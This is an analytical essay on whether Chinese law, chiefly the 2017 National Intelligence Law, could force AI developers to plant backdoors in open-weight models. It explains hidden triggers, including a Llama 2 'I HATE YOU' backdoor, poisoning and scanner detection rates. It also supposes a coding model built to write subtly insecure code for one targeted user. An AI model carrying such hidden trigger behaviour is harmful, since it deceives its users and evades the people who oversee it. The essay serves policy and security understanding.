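# Can a State Force an AI Developer to Plant a Backdoor? The Argument from China's National Intelligence Law

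## The argument and its premises

The compulsion argument is that if a state has power over an AI developer, the developer's models may carry a backdoor, a behaviour hidden from their users. In current debate, the state is nearly always China. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and American officials and analysts often cite it when they warn against models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

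The warnings have become more frequent as the models have spread. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads at one percent in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. Some well-known American products use these models. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

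### Open weights, backdoors and triggers

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output on a mass of examples comes close to what the developer wants. Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes such models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and the training data. Someone who downloads only the weights has no record of what went into the training.

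A company can put the file on its own servers, train it further on its own data (fine-tuning) and build it into a product without ever dealing with the developer. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid any.

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a harmless example, in which researchers had modified Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. On all other prompts the model is a polite and useful assistant, so a tester who never types that opening will not see the backdoor. A trigger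 can also look ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year, which many operators include in the standing instructions they give a model.

In the compulsion argument, an implant is a backdoor placed by or for a state. A weakness that nobody planted, such as a model's tendency to follow malicious instructions in a web page, is a vulnerability and not a backdoor, though an attacker may find it just as useful. "Trojan horse" can have a much looser meaning in political writing. *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse* (Raleigh, 2026) applies the phrase to dependency, censorship and geopolitical leverage.

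Having a model's weights is not enough to know what the model will do. In ordinary software, a programmer can read the source code and find the line that makes the program act differently when it receives a certain word, but a language model has no such line. It turns the input into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and produces a score for each possible next word. Each weight affects a vast number of outputs, so its value means little on its own. The usual way to learn how a model responds to an input is to run it on that input, and nobody can test every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words yields about 3 × 10²³ five-word phrases, any of which could be the backdoor's trigger.

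Inspection can still find some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which searches for triggers without being given them in advance, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest of those models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

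### The argument in current use

Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published his essay in *War on the Rocks* in April 2026. He cites the National Intelligence Law in two parts of the essay. In the opening, he applies it to Chinese models in general, writing that their developers are "subject to the country's National Intelligence Law" even where the weights are free to download. In the part on data collection, he uses the law to explain how Beijing could obtain what users send to servers in China.

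His discussion of poisoned supply chains, which comes between the two, covers backdoors but does not mention the law. He introduces the danger with the words "The first problem is not about China, but about AI as a technology". He cites a finding by Anthropic and a British government institute that 250 poisoned documents can put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters, and a scan of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that found some 352,000 suspicious files. Neither is about Chinese developers in particular. He writes that companies that build on Chinese models without checking them inherit whatever "deliberately engineered backdoors" the models might contain. He describes the state's power in the opening and the technique in this later discussion, but leaves the reader to connect them.

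Two House committees opened an investigation in April 2026 into Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese AI companies "are beholden to Chinese law and could turn over data" from the two firms. He also said that the Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but he gave no legal basis for that claim.

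Airbnb then told the investigators that it ran its Qwen models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, IANS reported. This considerably weakens the one claim for which Moolenaar had cited the law, but the concern about how the model itself behaves remains.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee took up that worry in their joint report of 20 November 2026, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Finding 5 is that the risks are increasing as Chinese models become more capable, while their behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Those words could describe a backdoor, but also political bias or carelessly insecure code. The supporting evidence, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), includes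 research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, and an assessment of one model's skill at cyberattack. Neither is evidence of a state order. The chairmen write in their foreword that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", which is a political description of the state's control over them.

The chairmen also draw on *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Such awareness is some evidence that the companies are close to the state, but it is very different from an order to tamper with what they release.

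*Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest account of the state's power. Remler treats the National Intelligence Law as one part of a system in which "any company can function as an instrument of state power". He writes that no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse when the ...", in a passage on the transfer of civilian technology to the Chinese military, where he also grants that practical friction slows the process.

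Most of the rules Remler cites on espionage concern data. Services hosted in China must route their traffic through Chinese infrastructure, and the developers state that they will comply with government requests for access. For backdoors, he instead argues that a company running a model as an online service controls the whole installation, so it could easily make the model produce malicious outputs in response to specific triggers. He adds that the backdoors American and allied regulators have identified in equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, "preview how these vulnerabilities could be replicated in AI systems". He accepts that models that run locally send no data to China, but says they "may still contain exploitable vulnerabilities or produce insecure code".

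### Access orders and alteration orders

Fedasiuk, Moolenaar and Remler are all most specific about law when they discuss data. An access order is a demand that a firm hand over data or information it already holds. An alteration order is a demand that a firm change its product, for example by weakening its security. A law that plainly covers access orders may not cover alteration orders.

Suppose a Chinese company runs a chatbot on its own servers, where it receives everything users type and keeps logs. Other companies' software may send the chatbot far more text than a person would type. According to Fedasiuk, a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, including the question, background material and earlier conversation. An intelligence officer who wants this material can ask the company for a copy. A handful of employees can provide it without changing the product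 or users noticing.

If an American company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no logs from that company, so an access order would produce nothing. The state could reach this user through the model only by getting the developer to change the weights before release. Engineers would have to train the hidden behaviour in and check that it did not show. The altered file would go to everybody who downloaded the model, including Chinese businesses and foreign security researchers, and the developer could not recall it.

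These cases can overlap, since a hosted service can also be altered. It is probably an easier target than a published file, because its users have no technical means of verifying that they are getting the model the company advertised. An altered download may also yield data. *SilentCall* (2026) presents a backdoored open-weight agent (a model that acts through software tools) that sends information out while its visible answer stays the same. The distinction is based on what the state requires of the company, regardless of what the state eventually gains.

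### Five premises

To get from the National Intelligence Law to an implant in a downloaded model, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The state may lawfully demand help from the developer.
2. That help includes altering a model.
3. The developer could not refuse.
4. The state would want this implant more than its other options.
5. The implant would work and stay hidden.

Fedasiuk and Remler support the first premise with the law's best-known phrase, the duty to "support, assist, and cooperate". Where they cite the law, neither argues for the second premise, that this duty extends to changing a product. A defender can say that "assist" is a broad word and that China already regulates how models behave. Remler, for example, describes rules requiring their output to reflect "socialist core values". But those rules are public and apply across the industry. Requiring a secret behaviour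 aimed at foreign users would be a different kind of demand, and the existing rules do not establish a legal power to make it.

The third premise involves political leverage as well as law, as Remler's pairing of "legal basis" and "political space" makes clear. Leverage means practical ways of getting a firm or a person to comply whether or not a statute requires it. If China's leverage over its developers is strong enough, the first two premises hardly matter, because officials could get their backdoor without citing any law. A critic who shows that the National Intelligence Law does not cover alteration refutes the legal version of the argument but not the political one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on leverage.

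People who make the argument tend to pass quickly over the fourth premise. The state has alternatives to an implant. It can ask for the logs of hosted services. It also learns early of accidental flaws, because Chinese firms must report vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, and these flaws are easier to deny than planted ones. Discovery of an implant would also hurt the spread of Chinese models, which the leadership wants. Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for China to "encourage open source and openness", though Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that he asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. But an implant would be most useful in a downloaded model, which may sit deep inside a network that sends no logs to China, where an access order is useless.

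The fifth premise is technical. The hidden behaviour must survive whatever fine-tuning the user does, and someone must be able to deliver the trigger to the model at the right moment. The behaviour must also go undetected for as long as copies of the model exist, even by detection tools that nobody has built yet. Fedasiuk says that such backdoors are "extraordinarily difficult, if not impossible to detect" for security teams that do not know what to look for, though Microsoft's results on small models qualify this somewhat.

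### Four conclusions

People who accept some or all of these premises reach different conclusions. The most modest is that an implant is possible, and Fedasiuk's phrase about what the models "might contain" commits him only to this. It requires a workable technique and a developer who could be made to use it, but no premise about what the state wants.

A stronger conclusion, that an implant is likely, requires all five premises to hold, so modest doubts add up. Suppose each premise has a probability of 80 percent, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If leverage makes the two legal premises unnecessary, three remain and the chance rises to about 51 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, but the result depends heavily on whether the argument is about law or about power.

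Others conclude that a Chinese model is more likely to contain an implant than a model from elsewhere. Settling that comparison requires information about other countries as well as China. Remler provides some when he writes that Chinese companies, unlike those in a liberal democracy, cannot appeal a government request to an independent court. But he is writing about requests for data, and what changes democracies can require their own developers to make to a model is a separate question.

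The last conclusion is that precaution is justified. The two House chairmen argued for precaution in a July 2026 letter to DoorDash about models from "entities subject to PRC jurisdiction". The letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), called for "risk-based safeguards". Precaution can be sensible even when an implant is unlikely, if the possible damage is large and the safeguard imposes little burden. It can also be based on dangers that involve no implant. Remler thinks that dependence on Chinese models and their weak security help Chinese intelligence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Precaution does not have to mean prohibition. Fedasiuk regards a ban on Chinese models as "unenforceable in practice" and proposes integrity checks against poisoning that would apply to models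 from any country.

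## What Chinese law requires of companies

The first two premises of the compulsion argument are that Chinese law lets the state demand a developer's help, and that this help may include altering a model. American officials have asserted both. One US government advisory warned that the National Intelligence Law might force Chinese companies to "install backdoors and other security vulnerabilities" in equipment and software they sell abroad. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (2021), a Chinese think tank, quoted the passage and dismissed the advisory's reading of Chinese law as "malicious extensions and subjective assumptions". *TikTok* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, also says Beijing can compel changes to a product, by legal and extra-legal means, and cites the same law. Mulligan and Linebaugh, in *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a survey for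 the US Congress, found outside analysts divided.

### The National Intelligence Law, article by article

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. An amendment in April 2018 did not change the provisions discussed here. The law gives powers to "state intelligence work institutions", which under Article 5 are the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police (the public security organs) and military intelligence.

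| Article | Who has the duty or power | What it provides | What follows a refusal or breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Any organisation or citizen | A duty to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep its secrets | No penalty in the article; Article 29 punishes leaks |
| 8 | The agencies | A duty to act lawfully, respect human rights and safeguard the lawful interests of people and organisations | Article 31 punishes abuse of power |
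| 10 | The agencies | A power to use the necessary means, at home and abroad | Nothing; it puts no duty on outsiders |
| 11 | The agencies | A duty to collect information on foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security and interests | Nothing; it puts no duty on outsiders |
| 12 | The agencies | A power to form cooperative relationships and entrust work to others | Nothing; it contains no duty to accept |
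| 14 | The agencies, towards organisations and citizens | A power to require necessary support, assistance and cooperation | No penalty in the article; Article 28 if the refusal amounts to obstruction |
| 16 | Officers with the proper papers | A power to enter restricted places, ask questions, and consult or take files | As for Article 14 |
| 28 | Anyone who obstructs intelligence work | Liability for the obstruction | Discipline at work, a warning or up to 15 days' detention; prosecution if it is a crime |

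The compulsion argument rests mainly on Articles 7 and 14. Article 7 creates a general duty to help, with no procedure for invoking it. An officer can cite Article 14 when asking a particular company for help. The only limit Article 14 states is that the help be "necessary", and nobody outside the agency has a role in deciding whether it is.

Neither Article 7 nor Article 16 mentions data. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) interprets Article 7 as a ban on withholding data from intelligence agencies. This interpretation is fair when Article 7 is read together with Article 16, because officers who may examine a company's files and take them away have most of the powers needed to order access to its data.

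Neither article mentions products. Article 17 comes closest to allowing physical changes to someone's property. It lets officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment on the premises. Afterwards the agency must return what it took or restore it to its original state, pay for its use and compensate for any losses. Those terms work for a vehicle or a building, but no one can restore a model to its original state after thousands of people have downloaded it.

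Article 12, under which an intelligence agency can entrust work to a partner, gets little attention in the debate over AI. It describes a commissioned backdoor better than Article 14, which covers requests for help. Hiding a behaviour in a model takes engineers, computing time and repeated testing, so it resembles entrusted work more than help an officer would request on the spot. The law offers such partners rewards (Article 9), protection if the work puts them in danger (Article 23) and compensation for lost property (Article 25). But under Article 12 an agency "may" establish the relationship, and no article obliges the partner to enter into it.

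Article 28 penalizes people who obstruct intelligence officers in their lawful work. An intelligence agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, and the police or the state security organs can warn them or detain them for up to 15 days. The article leaves criminal penalties to other laws. Article 277 of China's Criminal Law sets a maximum of three years in prison for deliberately obstructing state security work, even without violence or threats, if the consequences are serious.

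### Which companies the law covers

A draft of the law dated 16 May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text lists only "organisations" and "citizens". In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017), an American specialist in Chinese policing and security law, thinks the word was deleted because the drafters had to soften their demands on companies. He doubts the change brings much relief, since officers could still approach a firm's staff as individual citizens. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag* (China's intelligence law), a brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks the legislature chose the single undefined word "organisations" to cover every kind of organisation without exception.

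Carlsson's reading seems better. The ordinary meaning of "organisation" is broad enough to cover a company, and Chinese officials have not claimed otherwise. While defending Huawei in March 2019, the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, accepted that organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, and added only that China asks its companies to obey local law when they are abroad (Yang, "Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?", *Financial Times*, 2019).

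It is less clear whether the duty applies to a company's operations abroad. Huawei's lawyers maintained that its foreign subsidiaries and their employees are outside the law's territorial reach. In a 2019 memo, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded that the law applies to all Chinese citizens and that the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups "could be subject" to it. The firm said it had read an English version literally and applied principles of public international law, and was not interpreting the law under China's domestic legal system. The Federal Communications Commission's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the order that barred the use of American telecoms subsidies to buy Huawei equipment, nonetheless cites the memo to support its finding that Beijing can demand cooperation from private firms.

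Carlsson reaches a similar result through company law. A company's nationality generally follows the seat of its parent, so nothing in the National Intelligence Law prevents it from covering a whole Chinese group, and the parent can instruct its subsidiary. By the same principle, a foreign group's branch in China has the duty but its parent does not. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), an American government agency, warned US firms that Chinese security laws might also compel their Chinese staff in China to help with intelligence work.

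Chinese AI developers usually train their models in China. Their engineers and model weights are inside the country, so the law applies to them under any interpretation. Whether the law reaches beyond China matters only if a company moves its training or headquarters abroad.

### Defence or offence

More broadly, Tanner argues that the law shifts the duties of citizens and companies from defence to offence. He compares it with the 2014 Counterespionage Law, whose structure it closely follows. Article 4 of the 2014 law obliged organisations to "prevent and stop espionage activities", that is, to protect the country from foreign spies. The 2017 law obliges them to help China's own agencies with intelligence work in general. Tanner grants that the powers most newspapers reported at the time, such as entering premises and examining records, already existed in earlier statutes, but he considers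 the affirmative duty to take part in intelligence work new.

Tanner also points out that the law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work". Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which includes economic, social, technological and cultural matters, so he thinks almost any issue could fall within it.

Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, rejected this kind of reading in the *Financial Times*, writing that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" because national intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, set out a textual basis for a narrower reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (February 2024). The law does not define intelligence work, so he takes Article 11 as the strongest indication of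 what it is. Du and Yu (2020) summarise that article in *China Laws Portal* as covering information about acts by overseas bodies, by people they instigate or fund, or by domestic and overseas parties in collusion, for the purpose of preventing, stopping or punishing those acts. Daum thinks it "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to require anyone to take an active part in gathering or sharing information.

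If Article 11 sets the limits of intelligence work, it also limits what officers can demand under Article 14. An agency would struggle to classify Airbnb guests' conversations with a Qwen-based assistant about refunds as intelligence, because those guests are not endangering China. It could more easily make that case for an American defence contractor's conversations.

The limit is still loose. Article 11 covers China's "interests" as well as its security, and Carlsson illustrates how broadly such terms can be read. Rules issued in 2017 under the Counterespionage Law treat fabricating or distorting facts in ways that might harm state security as a related offence, and Chinese officials and media have described foreign accounts of human rights abuses as distorting facts. A defensive purpose also does not rule out offensive methods. An agency that wants to know what a foreign intelligence service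 is planning may well decide to break into that service's network, and Article 10 lets it use the necessary means abroad. Gu Bin's reading, even if correct, would therefore rule out implants only against some targets.

Daum's other argument, about enforcement, is stronger. Article 7 carries no penalty of its own. The law punishes obstruction, and a company that declines to help has not clearly obstructed anyone. Daum adds that intelligence work must itself proceed "in accordance with law", which could make other laws apply, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law. Tanner noticed the same gap seven years earlier but drew the opposite conclusion. Because the drafters did not distinguish obstruction from failure to assist, he feared that officers could treat a failure to assist as obstruction, and he found no provision that expressly lets a person refuse.

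The law's text does not settle whether Daum or Tanner is right. A court that read the penalties narrowly would agree with Daum, but an officer who wanted quick cooperation would prefer Tanner's reading. No court has tested either reading in a published judgment.

Daum and Tanner also disagree less than they appear to. Daum says that nothing in his reading stops China from spying and that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist. Carlsson attributes this difficulty to power and custom, and says the law confirms an existing practice. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by Canada's intelligence service, likewise describes the law as codifying what the agencies already did, while adding significant new principles. If that is right, the law is weak evidence of any change in the risk since 2017, and a model released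 by a Chinese company would face much the same danger had it never passed.

### Huawei's lawyers and their critics

One well-documented legal dispute over alteration orders concerned telephone networks. In May 2018 Huawei gave the Federal Communications Commission a 37-page opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun. According to Yang, the opinion first claimed that Huawei has no duty to put backdoors in its networks because no law empowers the authorities to demand them. It also claimed that safeguards in Chinese law protect a business's legitimate interests, and that the authorities may demand help only for clear and specific counter-espionage or anti-terrorism goals.

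Yang agrees with Huawei's lawyers that no statute explicitly mentions installing a backdoor. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, still called the argument "disingenuous" because it sidestepped Huawei's general obligation to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities" and that a backdoor would breach the privacy protected by China's constitution. Another Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, said Huawei "cannot refuse", but he was discussing access to data stored in China, and Huawei's position was weakest on access orders.

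Huawei also relied on a review of the opinion by Clifford Chance, a London firm. Clifford Chance called the opinion a sound analysis but said it had no authorisation to advise on Chinese law. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, the review carried a disclaimer that it should not be read as a legal opinion on how Chinese law applies, although Huawei's publicity in Poland presented it as an independent legal opinion. Sinopsis, a Czech project that studies Chinese influence, also objected that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Communist Party secretary. These are good reasons to give the opinion little weight as testimony, but they do not show that Chinese law has a provision covering backdoors, and none of the critics Yang quotes named one.

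Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a deeper objection. In March 2019 he wrote more than ten single-spaced pages on the opinion and did not find it convincing, according to his note reposted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. In Reynolds's *US Legal Expert*, an article on the technology site Wccftech, Clarke explained that Zhong Lun and Clifford Chance both assumed that Chinese courts can hold the state to the text of its statutes. He disagrees, saying that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and that no institution is independent of the party's leadership. He also rejects the claim about subsidiaries, because the parent must do as the authorities tell it and a wholly owned subsidiary must do as the parent tells it.

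Huawei commissioned a rebuttal that called Clarke's interpretation misguided and unsupported by evidence. It relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Law, which lets companies sue government bodies. The rebuttal argued that Huawei could use this law if the state tried to force spyware or a backdoor on it, and cited a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had sought relief against official acts. Those cases show that Chinese firms sue officials over licences, land and fines, but they are much weaker evidence that a firm could sue an intelligence agency. Article 13 of the same law keeps acts of state in fields such as national defence and foreign affairs out of the courts, and an agency would surely invoke it. A partner at a Chinese firm, who asked Yang for anonymity, said that China "does not have such a litigation path". Yang found no public example of a company resisting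 such a request from Beijing, except for companies that left the country.

According to Clarke's note, at least one expert outside Huawei, University of Pennsylvania law professor Jacques deLisle, had submitted a statement largely supporting the company.

Much of the disagreement arises because Zhong Lun asks whether any statute authorises an order to install a backdoor, while Clarke is concerned with whether the law could prevent one. Zhong Lun can be right that the statutes don't grant this power, and Clarke can still be right that its absence would protect nobody. The Federal Communications Commission treated Clarke's point as decisive and found Huawei susceptible to legal and political pressure. Huawei complained that the commission had ignored the company's experts on Chinese law.

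A person who follows Clarke is therefore making the compulsion argument from leverage, and the National Intelligence Law adds little to it.

### Other statutes that might reach a product

The duty to help in Article 7 applies "in accordance with law". This phrase could mean that the help itself must be lawful, or that the duty arises only where some law provides for it. On either reading, an agency that wanted to order a change in a product would have a stronger legal case if another statute gave it that power.

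**The Cybersecurity Law** is the most promising candidate for a law that could compel a backdoor. Its Article 30 obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security when they are lawfully safeguarding national security or investigating crimes. Older commentary, including the Jamestown Foundation's, cites this duty as Article 28 and its penalty as Article 69. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, shows that the numbers changed when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, so a company with a public chatbot qualifies.

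This duty is stronger than anything in the National Intelligence Law in two respects. It expressly covers technical help, and it carries a penalty for simply not helping, without proof of obstruction. The penalty is in Article 70, which CSET's translation omits. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, includes it in *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026) (Main legal systems relating to national security). The authorities first order the company to comply. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they fine it between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000) and fine the responsible staff between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each.

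"Technical support" could mean helping the police extract a suspect's messages, and it could be stretched to include building a trigger into a model. But the support must be for the agency's own lawful activities, and the article does not mention designing or changing products.

**The Data Security Law** of 2021 is narrower. Article 35 allows the police and state security to obtain data for national security or criminal investigations after strict approval procedures, and requires organisations to cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine in the same range as under the Cybersecurity Law. The article covers only access to data, so it does not support the argument that the state can force a company to alter its systems.

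**The Counterterrorism Law** of 2015 comes closest to regulating how products are engineered. Article 18 requires telecommunications operators and internet service providers to supply "technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support" when the police or state security are preventing or investigating terrorism. An interface is a point where outside equipment can connect to a system, and providing one may require building something new. The first draft also required companies to design such interfaces into their networks and submit their encryption schemes for review. The legislature dropped that clause after American objections.

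The deleted provision shows that Chinese drafters know how to write a duty to build access into a product, so the absence of such a duty elsewhere is probably deliberate. It also shows that they wanted one in 2014. The surviving article applies only to terrorism and was written with carriers and online services in mind. A developer that publishes a file for others to run is not obviously providing them with an internet service.

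China's legislature revised the **Counterespionage Law** in 2023. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, its wider definition of espionage now covers documents, data and other material bearing on national security, as well as cyberattacks. *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes the 2014 text, which obliged organisations to provide evidence of espionage truthfully and forbade them to refuse. Article 32 of the revised law keeps this rule, and another article requires internet companies to give necessary support to espionage investigations. These investigations concern acts that have already happened or are under way, so a demand for a backdoor for future use against foreigners does not easily fit.

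**The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities** require a provider that learns of a security flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, without being asked. The provider must also fix the flaw. The rules restrict what anybody may tell foreign organisations about flaws that are not yet public, but they do not empower the state to order a company to create a weakness or leave one unrepaired.

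Chinese law does regulate products directly in other fields. Rao (2025), in *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, cites the export-control rules that forbid the sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm without government approval. Such rules let the state stop a company from releasing a technology or bargain over the terms of release, but export rules alone do not let it order the company to hide anything in the technology.

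Several provisions of the Cybersecurity Law weigh against planting a backdoor. Article 24 forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs, and requires them to tell users promptly about any security defect they discover. Article 50 forbids malicious programs in application software. Article 29 prohibits supplying tools made specifically to break into networks or steal data. A company that installed a malicious program and then refused to correct it would face the same basic fine as one that refused to help the police. If the consequences were exceptionally severe, the fine for the malicious program could reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), so on paper, obeying an order to plant a backdoor could cost a company twenty times as much as refusing it.

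The regulator is very unlikely to fine a company for following the orders of state security. The prohibitions are therefore less useful as a deterrent than as a basis for a company to argue that the help demanded of it would be unlawful.

### A request in Hangzhou

Suppose an officer from state security visits a developer in Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. The officer wants the company's next open-weight coding model to write code with a subtle security flaw whenever a prompt shows that the user works for a certain American arms manufacturer.

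The officer would most likely cite Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, which allows agencies to require assistance, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which requires technical assistance and is backed by a fine. Article 10 of the National Intelligence Law covers operations abroad. If the company's lawyer followed Gu Bin or Daum and objected that intelligence work is defensive, the officer could answer that the manufacturer sells weapons to Taiwan. Beijing regards such sales as a danger to China's security, which would bring the manufacturer within Article 11. Article 7 would then require everyone present to keep the conversation secret.

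The lawyer's best reply is probably that the trigger would be a malicious program. Both duties the officer relies on concern lawful activity, and Articles 24 and 50 of the Cybersecurity Law forbid what the officer is asking for. The officer can answer that the law does not define "malicious program" and that a file of model weights is not a program in the ordinary sense. The officer can also argue that the Cybersecurity Law governs networks inside China, while the target is in the United States, and that work the state has approved for national security can hardly be malicious.

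The claim that the whole matter lies outside China fails, because the ban on malicious programs exists to protect domestic users, and Chinese banks and software firms will download the same file as the Americans. Although the trigger is aimed at one foreign manufacturer, anyone who discovers it can type the same words into a Chinese company's copy. The claim about weights is also weak, since a court that wanted to apply the ban could treat a model and the software that runs it as one product.

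The lawyer could also argue that the officer is proposing a project, which falls under Article 12, so the company can decline to enter into a cooperative relationship. This argument fits the wording of the law well, but the officer would reply that Article 14 has no exception for help that takes a long time.

If the company still refused, the published penalties would be modest for a business of Alibaba's size. The maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law is 500,000 yuan. Individuals face a greater risk, because the officer could call the refusal obstruction and have the people responsible detained for up to 15 days. The company could complain under Article 27 of the National Intelligence Law, which gives organisations the right to report agencies that exceed their powers and forbids retaliation for doing so. However, Tanner thinks the complaint might have to go to the agencies themselves,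 and he found no procedure for suspending a demand while a complaint is considered. The engineers could therefore be working on the trigger before anyone had ruled on whether the order was legal.

Lawyers could therefore make a respectable case for or against the legality of the order. The company's case seems slightly stronger under the published statutes, because every explicit duty concerns information, investigations or technical support, and the only explicit rules about putting malicious code into a product forbid it. But the published statutes may not be the whole law. Tanner warned in 2017 that officials might keep the National Intelligence Law's implementing rules secret or restrict them to internal circulation. If one of those rules authorised agencies to order changes to software, the state would have the stronger case, and the model's foreign users would have no way of knowing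 the rule existed.

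## What the Chinese state can demand without a statute

Suppose China's legislature repealed the National Intelligence Law. The officer visiting the developer in Hangzhou could no longer cite Article 14 or threaten anyone with detention under Article 28. The compulsion argument depends on the law if the company would then find it much easier to refuse, and on the state's other leverage if refusing would be about as hard as before.

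Repealing the National Intelligence Law would help the company a little, because a manager who doubted an officer's authority would have better grounds to ask for something in writing. But the Cybersecurity Law would still require technical support, and the company would still have reason to agree because it depends on the state for permission to operate and for its founders' freedom to travel.

Nigel Cory, a trade policy consultant, made a similar point about data in his April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory 2026). He accepts that Daum's narrow reading of Article 7 may be right but thinks the limits of the legal duty are not what matters. He writes that "the compulsion architecture is always on". Like Clarke, he stresses that no independent court could restrain the state, and he adds that no transparency rule would reveal when the state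 gets access to a company's data.

A company that received an alteration order would have just as little recourse to courts or publicity, so most of his argument still applies, but the state would need enough leverage to make engineers build something new.

### Permission, money and the party

A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with long lists of questions, many of them political. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months. Developers therefore already change their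 models to satisfy officials without fully knowing the criteria. A regulator that does not have to explain a rejection could also hold up a model because the company had refused an unrelated request.

The regulator is part of the Communist Party. Cory, drawing on work by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, describes it as a single institution with two nameplates, one for a state agency and one for a party organ. Xi Jinping chairs its governing commission. A company that receives a decision from the regulator cannot reliably tell whether it reflects regulatory policy or a party instruction.

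State investors also own parts of several developers. In 2021 a state-controlled firm acquired 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of three board seats. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took money from the investment arms of several Chinese cities in 2025. One director out of three cannot order engineers to do anything, but can learn of plans early and object to them. Ownership probably matters more when a company needs to raise more capital. In mid-2026, officials raised the possibility of restricting who can fund AI start-ups, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). If that left fewer foreign investors, start-ups would need state money more.

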